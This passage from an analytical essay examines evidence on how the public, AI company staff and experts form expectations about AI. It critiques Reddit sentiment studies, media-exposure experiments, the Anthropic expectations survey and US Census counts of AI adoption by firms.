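A study of an earlier period seemed to show that technology forums are unusually divided. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, gathered 33,912 comments about AI from 388 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and early June 2023. Their main comparison used the 18,764 comments in the ten busiest forums. They classed seven of these as technology forums, including r/singularity, r/technology and r/ChatGPT. The other three were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets (an investors' forum) and r/slatestarcodex (which grew up around a blog).

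A program scored each comment for words that express emotion, and Qi and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the scores:

score = α₀ + α₁ × Tech + error

Comments in technology forums scored higher on average than comments in other forums, by 0.056 for positive emotion and 0.102 for negative emotion. Qi and colleagues concluded from this that technology forums were more polarised.

The conclusion doesn't follow from those two averages. Polarisation means that people gather at opposite ends of a scale. If every member of a forum wrote one delighted sentence and one angry one, the forum would score high on both kinds of emotion without being divided into camps. The differences are also small. If the program reported the percentage of words in each category, as it normally does, the technology forums used about one more negative-emotion word per thousand. The difference in positive emotion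 was only weakly significant.

The choice of forums also weakens the comparison. A forum about the future and one for readers of a particular blog do not represent ordinary people well, and r/singularity alone supplied 44% of the comments from technology forums. Yet the University of Rochester amplified this modest result about emotion words in its press release, *Who is more polarized about AI*, which described the technology community as more strongly divided than "the general public". The release mentioned nearly 34,000 comments, but the comparison used little more than half of them. The computer scientist Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the division to commenters' personal knowledge, which the study did not measure.

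Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label comments and found that positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, while the reverse was true on r/technology, r/artificial and r/aiwars. A reader who visited only r/singularity could therefore have come away thinking that nearly everyone was hopeful about AI. It is less clear whether members of each forum agreed with one another. On r/aiwars, where much of the discussion was about AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments, nearly five each, so they may have known one another's views well without sharing them.

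### Sentiment is not expectation

People's feelings about AI are a poor guide to what they expect it to do. Someone who complains that Claude's usage limits are too low probably thinks highly of Claude, and someone who fears losing their job to AI may expect more of it than a cheerful user who wants help with emails.

People's sentiment about AI can differ greatly from what they expect it to do. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 American adults by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Their index of sentiment about AI stood at 42 out of 100, more negative than positive, yet respondents expected AI to make the economy grow, though without adding jobs. A program that sorted their comments into positive and negative would miss this expectation.

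The nearest evidence of expectations in the Reddit data is complaints that a product fell short of them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that such complaints rose by 19.4 percentage points as a share of posts after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the largest rise of any theme. Users had believed the company's demonstration of live conversation by voice and camera, and objected when they found that they could not yet use it. Their complaints do not show what they thought AI would be able to do in five years, which nobody could yet check.

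### What people inside an AI company expect

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic mostly the same questions about the future for their report, *The AI expectations gap*. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the American population. Anthropic polled its own staff and received 1,334 responses from all departments, which it did not weight.

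The questions about ability covered eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed widely about the coming years:

| Question | US adults | Responding Anthropic staff |
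|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030, calculated from the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

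The discovery question is the best for comparing expectations, because both groups were forecasting the same event. Questions about people's own jobs are harder to compare, because a nurse and a programmer who agree entirely about AI can still give very different answers. Some of the gap between 28% and 75% must therefore come from the kinds of jobs people have at Anthropic.

The answer options also affected the results. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded them from the results for that question. If the same range applies to the discovery question, 39% of those with an opinion is about 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The online panel also leaves out people who do not use the internet.

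The public also had high expectations. Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model, and the public's median of 5.4% is roughly twice the usual growth rate of the American economy. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Anthropic's staff may turn out to be right, but nobody can calculate either group's expectation gap for this question before 2030.

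Anthropic's staff are not alone in expecting more from AI than the public does. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. Those figures measure attitudes, but the two groups' forecasts also differed. The experts expected 30% of American adults to use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public expected 20%. However, many of the experts may work in similar places and read the same people.

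### Information, self-selection or reinforcement

People who work on AI may expect more because they know more. According to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees in August 2026. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. They have seen a workplace change quickly, and may also know about unreleased systems. Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. To them, this suggests that the two groups reason alike about the labour market but have had different experiences of what AI can do.

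The agreement about present abilities makes it unlikely that the public is simply out of date. The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve, and on that question experience inside one company can mislead as well as inform. Software work suits AI agents well, and Anthropic has reorganised itself around them. An employee who has seen coding speed up greatly may expect the same in hospitals or building firms, where similar gains could take much longer. This problem affects the discovery question less, because discovery does not depend on firms changing how they work.

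Self-selection would produce the same gap even if employees learned nothing at work. People who think AI will transform science have more reason to apply to an AI company than people who think it is a passing fashion, and employees who lose faith in AI have more reason to leave. Staff who answer an internal poll may also differ from those who ignore it. Self-selection almost certainly explains part of the 52-point gap, but a single survey cannot show how much. Comparing newcomers with people who joined years ago would help a little, though the company has hired different kinds of people over time.

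The echo-chamber explanation is that colleagues reinforce each other's views. They talk every day, read the same internal messages and share an interest in their employer's success. If staff arrive with high expectations and then hear mostly from people who share them, the mechanism in the simulation by Sasahara and colleagues could remove the remaining doubters or change their minds. Such a group would be likely to give an answer of 91%, but so would well-informed people looking at the same strong evidence. The figure alone therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

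A group's beliefs don't necessarily get worse when its members agree. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people in like-minded networks became more accurate and less polarised after they exchanged information. Engineers who compare notes on a new model may correct one another's mistakes even if all of them are optimists. They are more likely to be wrong about claims they cannot check, such as how soon AI will spread to industries none of them work in.

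Reinforcement has the least direct evidence of the three explanations. Wilmers and colleagues documented that staff have a different experience, and self-selection is hard to avoid in any company that people choose to join. But neither the Reddit studies nor the Anthropic survey followed the same people over time, so they cannot show that views hardened.

The missing study would follow people from the day they join a technology forum or an AI company. Every few months, researchers would ask them for numerical forecasts for a set date, such as the share of firms that will use AI by the end of 2028. They would also record whose posts each person read, and ask the same questions of similar people who never joined. If newcomers already gave higher forecasts than the others and then stayed at the same level, self-selection would be the main cause of the difference. If newcomers' forecasts rose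 after they joined, mainly among those who met few sceptics, reinforcement would be more likely. At the end of 2028, researchers could check whether those who joined had been better informed by comparing both groups' forecasts with the actual share.

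## What exposure does to people's expectations

Studies suggest that coverage quickly makes people aware of AI and can change how they feel about it, but has much weaker effects on what they expect it to do. In experiments, researchers gave people a text or a video and questioned them soon afterwards. In panel studies, they asked the same people the same questions several times over several months. One team interviewed journalists and copywriters about what had changed their minds. No study has yet tracked the forecasts of forum members over time.

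Few of these researchers set out to measure expectations. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and distinguished several concepts that researchers often conflate. A perception is how someone interprets AI's role in society, an attitude is how hopeful or sceptical they are about AI, and trust is their confidence in AI or the people behind it, but none of these is an expectation about what AI will do.

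The studies in the review use the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average. They hardly mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Almost 60% of the studies relied on surveys and about 12% on survey experiments, so there is far more evidence about what people think of AI than about what led them to think it.

### Students' forecasts of their own pay

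The experiment that comes closest to measuring expectations is in Huseynov's *ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (2023), which recruited 716 American students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Huseynov told them that the median starting salary for graduates was $59,600, then asked how likely they were to start on more than that, how likely a typical student in their subject was to do so, and what salary they expected.

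Each student next read one of two short passages about ChatGPT, based on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Both opened with the same paragraph about AI automating tasks that had once needed human creativity. In the hopeful version, students read that the tools would improve workers' abilities and might help the least skilled most. In the gloomy version, they read that companies would replace well-paid office jobs and that only a few people would benefit. Huseynov then asked the three questions again and divided each new answer by the old one.

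| Average of new answer ÷ old answer | Gloomy text (360 students) | Hopeful text (356 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of starting above $59,600 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Typical student's chance of starting above $59,600 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Own expected starting salary | 1.00 | 1.01 |

At these average ratios, a student who first put their chance at 60% would lower it to 54% after the gloomy text and to about 58% after the hopeful one. Huseynov calls the difference between the groups six percentage points, but it is 6% of the starting estimate, or between three and four points for this student. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12% of the starting estimate.

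Huseynov assigned the texts at random, so the difference between the groups is firm evidence of the tone's effect, but it is the only firm evidence of it. Both groups became less confident about their own prospects, which he attributes to reading about AI, whatever the tone. But no third group read about something else, so answering the same question twice could also have caused the fall. Just before the second round, he reminded the students that they had been discussing ChatGPT's effects on the labour market, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Others may have repeated their first answers from memory, since the whole study took a typical student about four minutes.

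Students' expected salaries did not change, even though they thought themselves less likely to earn more than the median. Both answers make sense if the students became less certain without lowering their best guess. Suppose a student expects $70,000 and thinks there is a two-in-three chance of earning within $15,000 of that. On a bell curve, the chance of earning more than $59,600 is then 76%. If the student widens the margin to $20,000 with the same best guess, the chance falls to 70%. Huseynov also suspects that students were unsure how AI would affect their pay. A researcher who had asked only about salaries would have found no change in expectations.

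Huseynov also compared the students with an ideal reasoner. He had shown them a rating of 76% for the magazine's factual quality, and he treated this as the chance that its news was right:

log-odds after = δ × log-odds before ± β × ln(0.76 ÷ 0.24)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the sign is plus for good news and minus for bad. For an ideal reasoner, δ and β are both 1. For the students, δ was 0.93, and β was 0.29 after the hopeful text and 0.74 after the gloomy one. With these values, a student who starts at 60% rises to 67% after good news, while an ideal reasoner would rise to 83%. After bad news, the student falls to 38% and the ideal reasoner to 32%.

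These changes are much larger than the averages in the table because Huseynov calculated them from only 476 students, excluding the third whose answers moved in the opposite direction to the text they read. The ideal figures also mean little, since a rating of a magazine's sourcing is not the chance that an article correctly predicts one student's salary. Huseynov concludes that bad news affected students more than good news. That may be true, but the general fall in confidence would also shrink any rise after the hopeful text and enlarge any drop after the gloomy one.

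### Human-like wording and alarming content

Critics of AI hype often object to words that make software sound human, such as "thinks" and "understands". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change readers' views. Between January and May 2026, 815 people in the United States answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of extracts from published articles. The extracts were about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

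Some participants read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues kept the content of the two versions the same. A further group of 97 read unedited extracts about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. The researchers added this group to check that a single reading could change anyone's views. They chose texts about risk because earlier research had suggested that a focus on risk can change how people see AI.

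The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Some asked for real forecasts, such as whether AI would manage medical treatment as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years. Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there was an effect ÷ probability of the data if there was none

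A factor far above 1 is evidence of an effect, and one far below 1 is evidence of little or no effect. The factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

After the alarming extracts, participants judged AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). For their combined answers about replacing human workers, the factor was about one seventh, meaning the data were seven times as probable if those views had not changed. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. The extracts therefore lowered people's opinion of AI without clearly changing their forecasts of what it would do, though the extracts were about catastrophe, not doctors or teachers.

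The safety-testing result is less secure than the one about society. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after, but asked different questions about testing, with the same set always first. Participants may have sounded less confident afterwards because the second set prompted more doubt. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same two sets.

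Human-like wording made little or no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one forecast, about teachers, but with so many comparisons this could easily be chance. Participants who read the alarming extracts later used more human-like language when describing a chatbot conversation.

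Hou and colleagues caution that a small effect could exist, or could build up over months of reading. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, so the result applies to careful readers. People who only skim a headline about a machine that "thinks" may respond differently. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that human-like vocabulary alone inflates what people expect of AI.

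The stance of a text seems to matter more than its vocabulary. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Americans who read a text presenting AI as a source of social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of friendly assistants or menacing film robots had no effect on their own. The experiment asked about developing, funding and banning AI, so it measured support rather than expectations.

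### Hype and the credibility of scientists

Hype could also affect whether people believe later claims. *The hype effect* reports an experiment in which 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance. The segments varied in how much hype they contained (none, a little or a lot), whether they presented good or bad outcomes, and what kind of source they came from. The amount of hype and the type of outcome each had at most a limited direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists.

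This result does not rule out an effect of hype on expectations. A viewer may think a scientist honest and come away expecting driverless cars next year, or may distrust an excited presenter and still remember the prediction. Viewers who felt more anxious gave scientists, journalists and news sources lower ratings. That link is weaker evidence than the comparison between videos, because the researchers assigned only the videos, and people who are nervous about AI may distrust its experts before they watch anything.

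### A year of ChatGPT news in the Netherlands

Experimenters choose what people read and when. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues studied ordinary reading in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), combining a repeated survey of Dutch adults with 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT, published by 11 news organisations between January and October 2023. They looked for a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly hostile public alarm, and did not find one.

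| Survey in 2023 | People in the sample | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected size of its effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Expected direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Awareness of ChatGPT rose by more than half in eight months, while expectations stayed near or slightly above the middle of the scale. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions, so each average covers a different group, and many participants dropped out. Being asked about ChatGPT may also have made some people notice it.

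To link the news to the answers, Dubèl and colleagues gave each person an exposure score:

exposure = ln(sum, over all outlets, of days read per week × recent articles on ChatGPT)

"Recent" means the four weeks before each survey. If a newspaper ran ten such articles, someone who read it six days a week would score ln 60, or about 4.1, and a weekly reader would score ln 10, or about 2.3. Similar scores also reflected how positively the articles discussed ChatGPT and how strongly they presented its effects.

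People with higher exposure scores learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45% of people with exposure one standard deviation below average would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 54% of those one standard deviation above. Keen newspaper readers may hear about everything earlier, regardless of the number of articles on ChatGPT. Dubèl and colleagues controlled for age, education, television news, social media, optimism about technology and digital skills, which removes some but not necessarily all of the differences between keen readers and other people.

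People exposed to more positive coverage did not come to expect AI to have a better effect on society, and stronger language in the coverage was not associated with a larger expected effect. The estimate for positive coverage was 0.04 standard deviations, or roughly a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale. The margin of error extends only to about an eighth of a point, so a large effect on this measure is unlikely.

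The weak point of the study by Dubèl and colleagues is its measurements. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and classified it as positive, negative or neutral, which worked fairly well (an alpha of 0.78 against a human coder). But no established measure existed for how large an effect an article predicted, so they used two substitutes. One was how one-sidedly positive or negative the sentences were. The other was the share of "strong" words minus the share of "weak" words, according to a dictionary. A calm sentence predicting that ChatGPT will take over half of all office work could score close to zero on both. They also asked about reading habits only once, at the start, and did not record which articles anyone read.

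In Huseynov's experiment, the texts caused the difference in answers, but people don't normally read one short passage and then fill in a form about it. The Dutch panel study followed people's everyday reading for months, but they chose what they read and the measures of content were rough.

### News habits and opinions about AI

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found a link between news and opinion in a nationally representative American panel from 2020. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both social progress and a Pandora's box when they described AI in their own words. Following such news also predicted how their support for AI changed between surveys. Science-fiction viewing and conversations about technology mattered only in combination with other factors.

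Brewer and colleagues had based their prediction on the "loudness hypothesis", the idea that whichever view appears most often in the news tends to win. In the period they studied, 55% of coverage included the social-progress story and 33% the Pandora's box story. If the hypothesis holds, a long run of mostly favourable articles could slowly raise support for AI even if each article had almost no effect. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found a similar link in a survey of 1,035 Americans, where technology news use and science-fiction viewing predicted support for AI image generators.

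The American and Dutch results are compatible because Brewer's team measured support for AI before ChatGPT existed, while Dubèl's team asked how large and how good ChatGPT's effect on society would be. In the 2020 study, Brewer's team surveyed the same people twice, which makes it easier to rule out that supporters of AI simply read more technology news. People whose enthusiasm was already growing may still have begun to follow the subject more closely.

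*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to AI in news and entertainment relates to people's numerical estimates of AI development, which are closer to expectations than general attitudes are. It draws on cultivation theory, which holds that heavy users of a medium gradually come to see the world as the medium presents it. Researchers in this tradition separate estimates of facts and quantities from broader attitudes, so they avoid treating a fear of AGI as a forecast of when it will arrive. However, a link between estimates and media use can run in either direction, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to read about it, and perhaps to watch films about it.

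### Journalists and copywriters

Coverage can also affect expectations indirectly, by persuading people to try the technology. Vicsek, Pintér and Bauer, in *Shifting job expectations in the era of generative AI hype*, interviewed 30 Hungarian journalists and copywriters in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and widely covered in the news. The interviewees said this coverage had prompted them to experiment with AI and rethink their roles, and their expectations about their jobs had shifted.

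The expectations of the Hungarian journalists and copywriters interviewed by Vicsek and colleagues shifted only to a limited extent. They expected AI to make their work faster and better but not to upend it, and copywriters were more open to using it than journalists. Some distrusted the exaggerated wording of the coverage. Many had tried ChatGPT, seen its mistakes and assumed that similar limits would remain. The interviews also point to optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. According to Corvinus University, where the researchers worked, interviewees considered themselves more adaptable than others in their field.

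Huseynov's students did not show this bias when they revised their answers. After reading the gloomy text, they lowered their estimates of their own chances at least as much as their estimates for a typical student in their subject. After reading the hopeful text, they still lowered their estimates for themselves but left those for the typical student about the same. Working journalists may differ because they have more evidence than students that they can adapt, or because they have more to lose by admitting that they cannot.

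Interviews can reveal influences that a questionnaire would miss, such as a news story that led someone to spend an afternoon with ChatGPT. But interviews cannot show how strong the influence was, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and may prefer to credit their own experience rather than a headline. It is also hard to tell how common such a change was from thirty volunteers in two writing professions in one country. Follow-up interviews a year later could have shown whether the moderate expectations lasted.

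### Direct use and resistance to hype

The interviews suggest that using AI protects people from hype because they see its faults first-hand. But that experience can also mislead them when the technology is improving quickly. Someone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and assumed later models would make the same errors would have underestimated them, although they might still have been right about their own job.

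Using AI does not always make people less worried about it. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed American adults and found that experience with a chatbot was one of the main factors associated with the level and direction of their concern about AI. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* found that people saw AI as more of a threat to human existence after being told about platforms where AI programs talk to one another without human involvement. The increase was largest among heavy users of AI, who may have found the idea easier to believe because they had already seen what the programs can do.

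Other signs of resistance are weaker than they look. Huseynov reports that science and engineering students reacted about equally to good and bad news, while other students reacted much more to bad news. The gap between the two reactions was 0.11 for science and engineering students and 0.59 for other students, but this comparison includes only the 476 students whose answers did not move in the opposite direction from the text they read. He reports a similar contrast between men and other students, but their gaps of 0.31 and 0.45 are too close to show that the groups really differed. The results were almost identical for students with grades in the upper and lower halves of the class.

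### From changed coverage to changed expectations

A run of enthusiastic articles can raise public expectations only if people notice the articles, adopt their view, change their forecasts and keep the new ones. The Dutch survey supports the first step. The experiments show that a text can sometimes change a reader's opinion of AI, at least when it takes a clear side. The evidence that forecasts change is much weaker. Huseynov found a modest change in one kind of forecast and none in another, and Hou and colleagues found little change in forecasts about work.

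Almost nothing is known about how long such changes last. Huseynov's students answered the second set of questions immediately after reading, and the sessions run by Hou and colleagues lasted 38 minutes on average. Neither team contacted the participants again. The Dutch data allow a rough guess. People who rated ChatGPT's effect one standard deviation above average in one survey rated it about half a standard deviation above average in the next, two to four months later. If a change caused by an article faded at the same rate, about half of it would be left by the next survey. A real change of mind could last longer, because people answer vague scales a little differently each time, which makes their opinions look less stable than they are.

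Reading one article has too small an effect to explain large differences in expectations. For a student who started at 60%, reading a hopeful text instead of a gloomy one made a difference of three or four points, while Anthropic's staff and the American public were 52 points apart on whether AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two questions are very different, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Repeated exposure might add up to a larger effect, or readers might stop paying attention after a few similar stories. To test this, researchers would need to send people different mixes of real articles every week for several months and ask for dated forecasts throughout.

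In the Dutch study, negative sentences about ChatGPT became less common in news coverage during 2023, and respondents' views of its effect on society became slightly more favourable. If the news had caused this change in opinion, the people who read the most favourable coverage should have changed their views most, but they did not. Readers may have passed the news on to friends and colleagues who didn't read it, so that the views of heavy and light readers changed together and comparing them hid the effect. Or the news may have had little influence, and people may have warmed to ChatGPT because they or someone they knew had begun to use it.

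## How many organisations use AI

Checking a forecast about the spread of AI requires a count of the firms that use it, and published counts vary widely. In May 2026, about 21% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that was under way that month, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 already ranged from about 5% to 40%.

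Differences in sample, definition, period and weighting explain much of the spread, but not all of it.

### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey comes closest to a count of all American firms. It covers about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, divided into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm answers about once every 12 weeks for a year. Since September 2023, the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. The main published rate gives each firm equal weight, regardless of size.

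When the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The newest figure, for 19 October to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which a consultant republishes the Bureau's results.

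AI use varies widely by sector and size. In spring 2026 about 40% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 14% in retail. Larger firms tend to use it more, but use does not rise steadily with size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 workers, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the national rate largely reflects very small businesses.

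The survey's main weakness is that most firms don't respond. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, give a response rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when the U.S. Census Bureau added extra questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses replied. The Bureau adjusts its results for nonresponse, but if owners who like AI are more likely to respond than similar owners who don't, the adjustment won't fully correct for that. The Bureau also doesn't edit the answers, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so errors from firms that misunderstood the question stay in the data.

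Another 10–11% of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI. Excluding them would have raised an 18% rate to about 20%, so they account for little of the gap with McKinsey's figure.

### Why the Census series has breaks in it

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this wording to capture substantial use and leave out small tasks like drafting emails. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Bonney and colleagues found that sales and marketing was the most common use, at 52% of firms with AI, and that production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

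Allen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the new wording raised the reported rate. Under the old wording, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 9.6% that month. The first survey with the new wording, covering 3 to 16 November, gave 17.3%. At the old pace of growth, the rate would have risen by less than one point in between, so the new wording probably accounts for about seven of the 7.7 extra points.

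A researcher might hope to join the two series by multiplying every old figure by 1.8, the ratio of 17.3 to 9.6. But the ratio differs by industry. In professional services, such as law and consulting, the change raised the rate by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, which was 159%:

old rate = rise in points ÷ proportional rise

professional services: 10.6 ÷ 0.47 = 22.6%, rising to 33.2%

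manufacturing: 7.5 ÷ 1.59 = 4.7%, rising to 12.2%

The old figures need multiplying by about 1.5 for professional services and 2.6 for manufacturing. The multipliers probably differ partly because consulting firms sell the documents they write, so using AI to help write them already counted under the old wording, while a factory's use of AI in its office did not. Any single multiplier would also go out of date as firms found new uses for AI.

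AI use rose from 3.7% to about 9.6% in two years under the old question, and from 17.3% to 24.6% in under 11 months under the new one. Combining the two series would show a rise from 3.7% to 25% in about three years, nearly sevenfold, but that comparison is not defensible because the question changed.

The Bureau changed the question again for the survey it began sending out on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives a longer list of examples. Willison, a programmer, wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. There is little sign so far that it has, as the national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The rate in health care and social assistance fell by three points when the wording changed, but it had also fallen by three points between late January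 and early February, when the wording stayed the same.

### Weighting by employment

Economists working with the Census data have also calculated an employment-weighted rate, which can be far from the firm-weighted one. In an imaginary group of 100 firms, 95 have 10 workers each, and 19 of those firms use AI. The other five have 400 workers each, and two of them use it. The firm-weighted rate is 21%, while the employment-weighted rate is about 34%.

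firm-weighted rate = (19 + 2) ÷ 100 = 21%

employment-weighted rate = (19 × 10 + 2 × 400) ÷ (95 × 10 + 5 × 400) = 990 ÷ 2,950 = 34%

Two firms employ 800 of the 990 workers at firms with AI. If one of them stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall by one point, to 20%, while the employment-weighted rate would fall by almost 14 points, also to 20%. The employment-weighted rate is therefore more sensitive to decisions by a few large employers.

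The American economy is about as lopsided as the example. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and these firms employed 32% of workers.

Weighting does not fully explain the differences between estimates, though. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked business executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Based on their answers, 78% of American workers were at firms that used AI, and 54% were at firms that used language models. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

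Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and Atlanta's 78% to weighting and the different mix of firms in the two samples. But weighting the Census rate by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points, which suggests that these factors matter less than Allen supposes. No other weights would close the rest, because even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the sectors that use AI most, the employment-weighted Census rate was only 60–70%.

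Most of the gap must then come from who replies and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that some Census respondents may still think the question covers only substantial use of AI. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form. They may also feel pressure to present their companies as users of AI. Managers on earnings calls similarly talked about AI without hiring for it, although a survey answer doesn't affect the share price. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same question to an executive and to the person who completes the Census form at the same firm.

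### What workers report

Surveys of individuals avoid having one person answer for thousands. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey about work that has run since 2020 and has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. Allen reports that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier.

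This measure is narrower than the Census Bureau's because it leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that forecast demand for spare parts. It is also broader in one way, because an employee who asks a chatbot to polish a letter counts as a user, whatever the employer has decided.

The employment-weighted rate for firms should normally be higher than the rate for individuals, because it counts everyone at a firm with AI, including people who never use it. The Atlanta figures fit this pattern: 54% of workers are at firms that use language models, and 41% use generative AI themselves. The Census figures don't fit it, since only 32% of workers were at firms that reported using AI.

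Answers to the Bureau's extra questions that winter show part of the reason. In 23% of firms, employing 41% of workers, staff used AI for work tasks, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it. The true share must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI without any workers using it for their tasks. If 3% of firms had done so, for example, the share would be 8%.

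The Census questions and the worker survey both gave 41%, but this is a coincidence, because they measured different things. In the worker survey, 41% of workers used generative AI themselves, while in the Census survey, the firms where anyone used it employed 41% of workers. For both figures to be right, everyone at those firms would have to use it and nobody elsewhere could. The worker survey also found that 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, and even that would require 86% of staff at those firms to be weekly users. The two surveys cover slightly different people, since the Census survey leaves out government employees and people who work alone for themselves, but it seems likely that many Census respondents did not know what their colleagues were doing.

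Business writers call unapproved use "shadow AI". Allen doubts that it is still a major reason for the gaps between surveys, given how many executives say their firms use AI. This is a fair point about the large employers that dominate an employment-weighted rate. But the owner of a thirty-person firm may have no policy on chatbots, so it is hard to say whether a bookkeeper who uses one is hiding it or hasn't been asked. The MIT report on failed AI pilots found a much larger gap between what staff used and what their companies paid for, but its findings were based on a few dozen organisations.

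### What payments record

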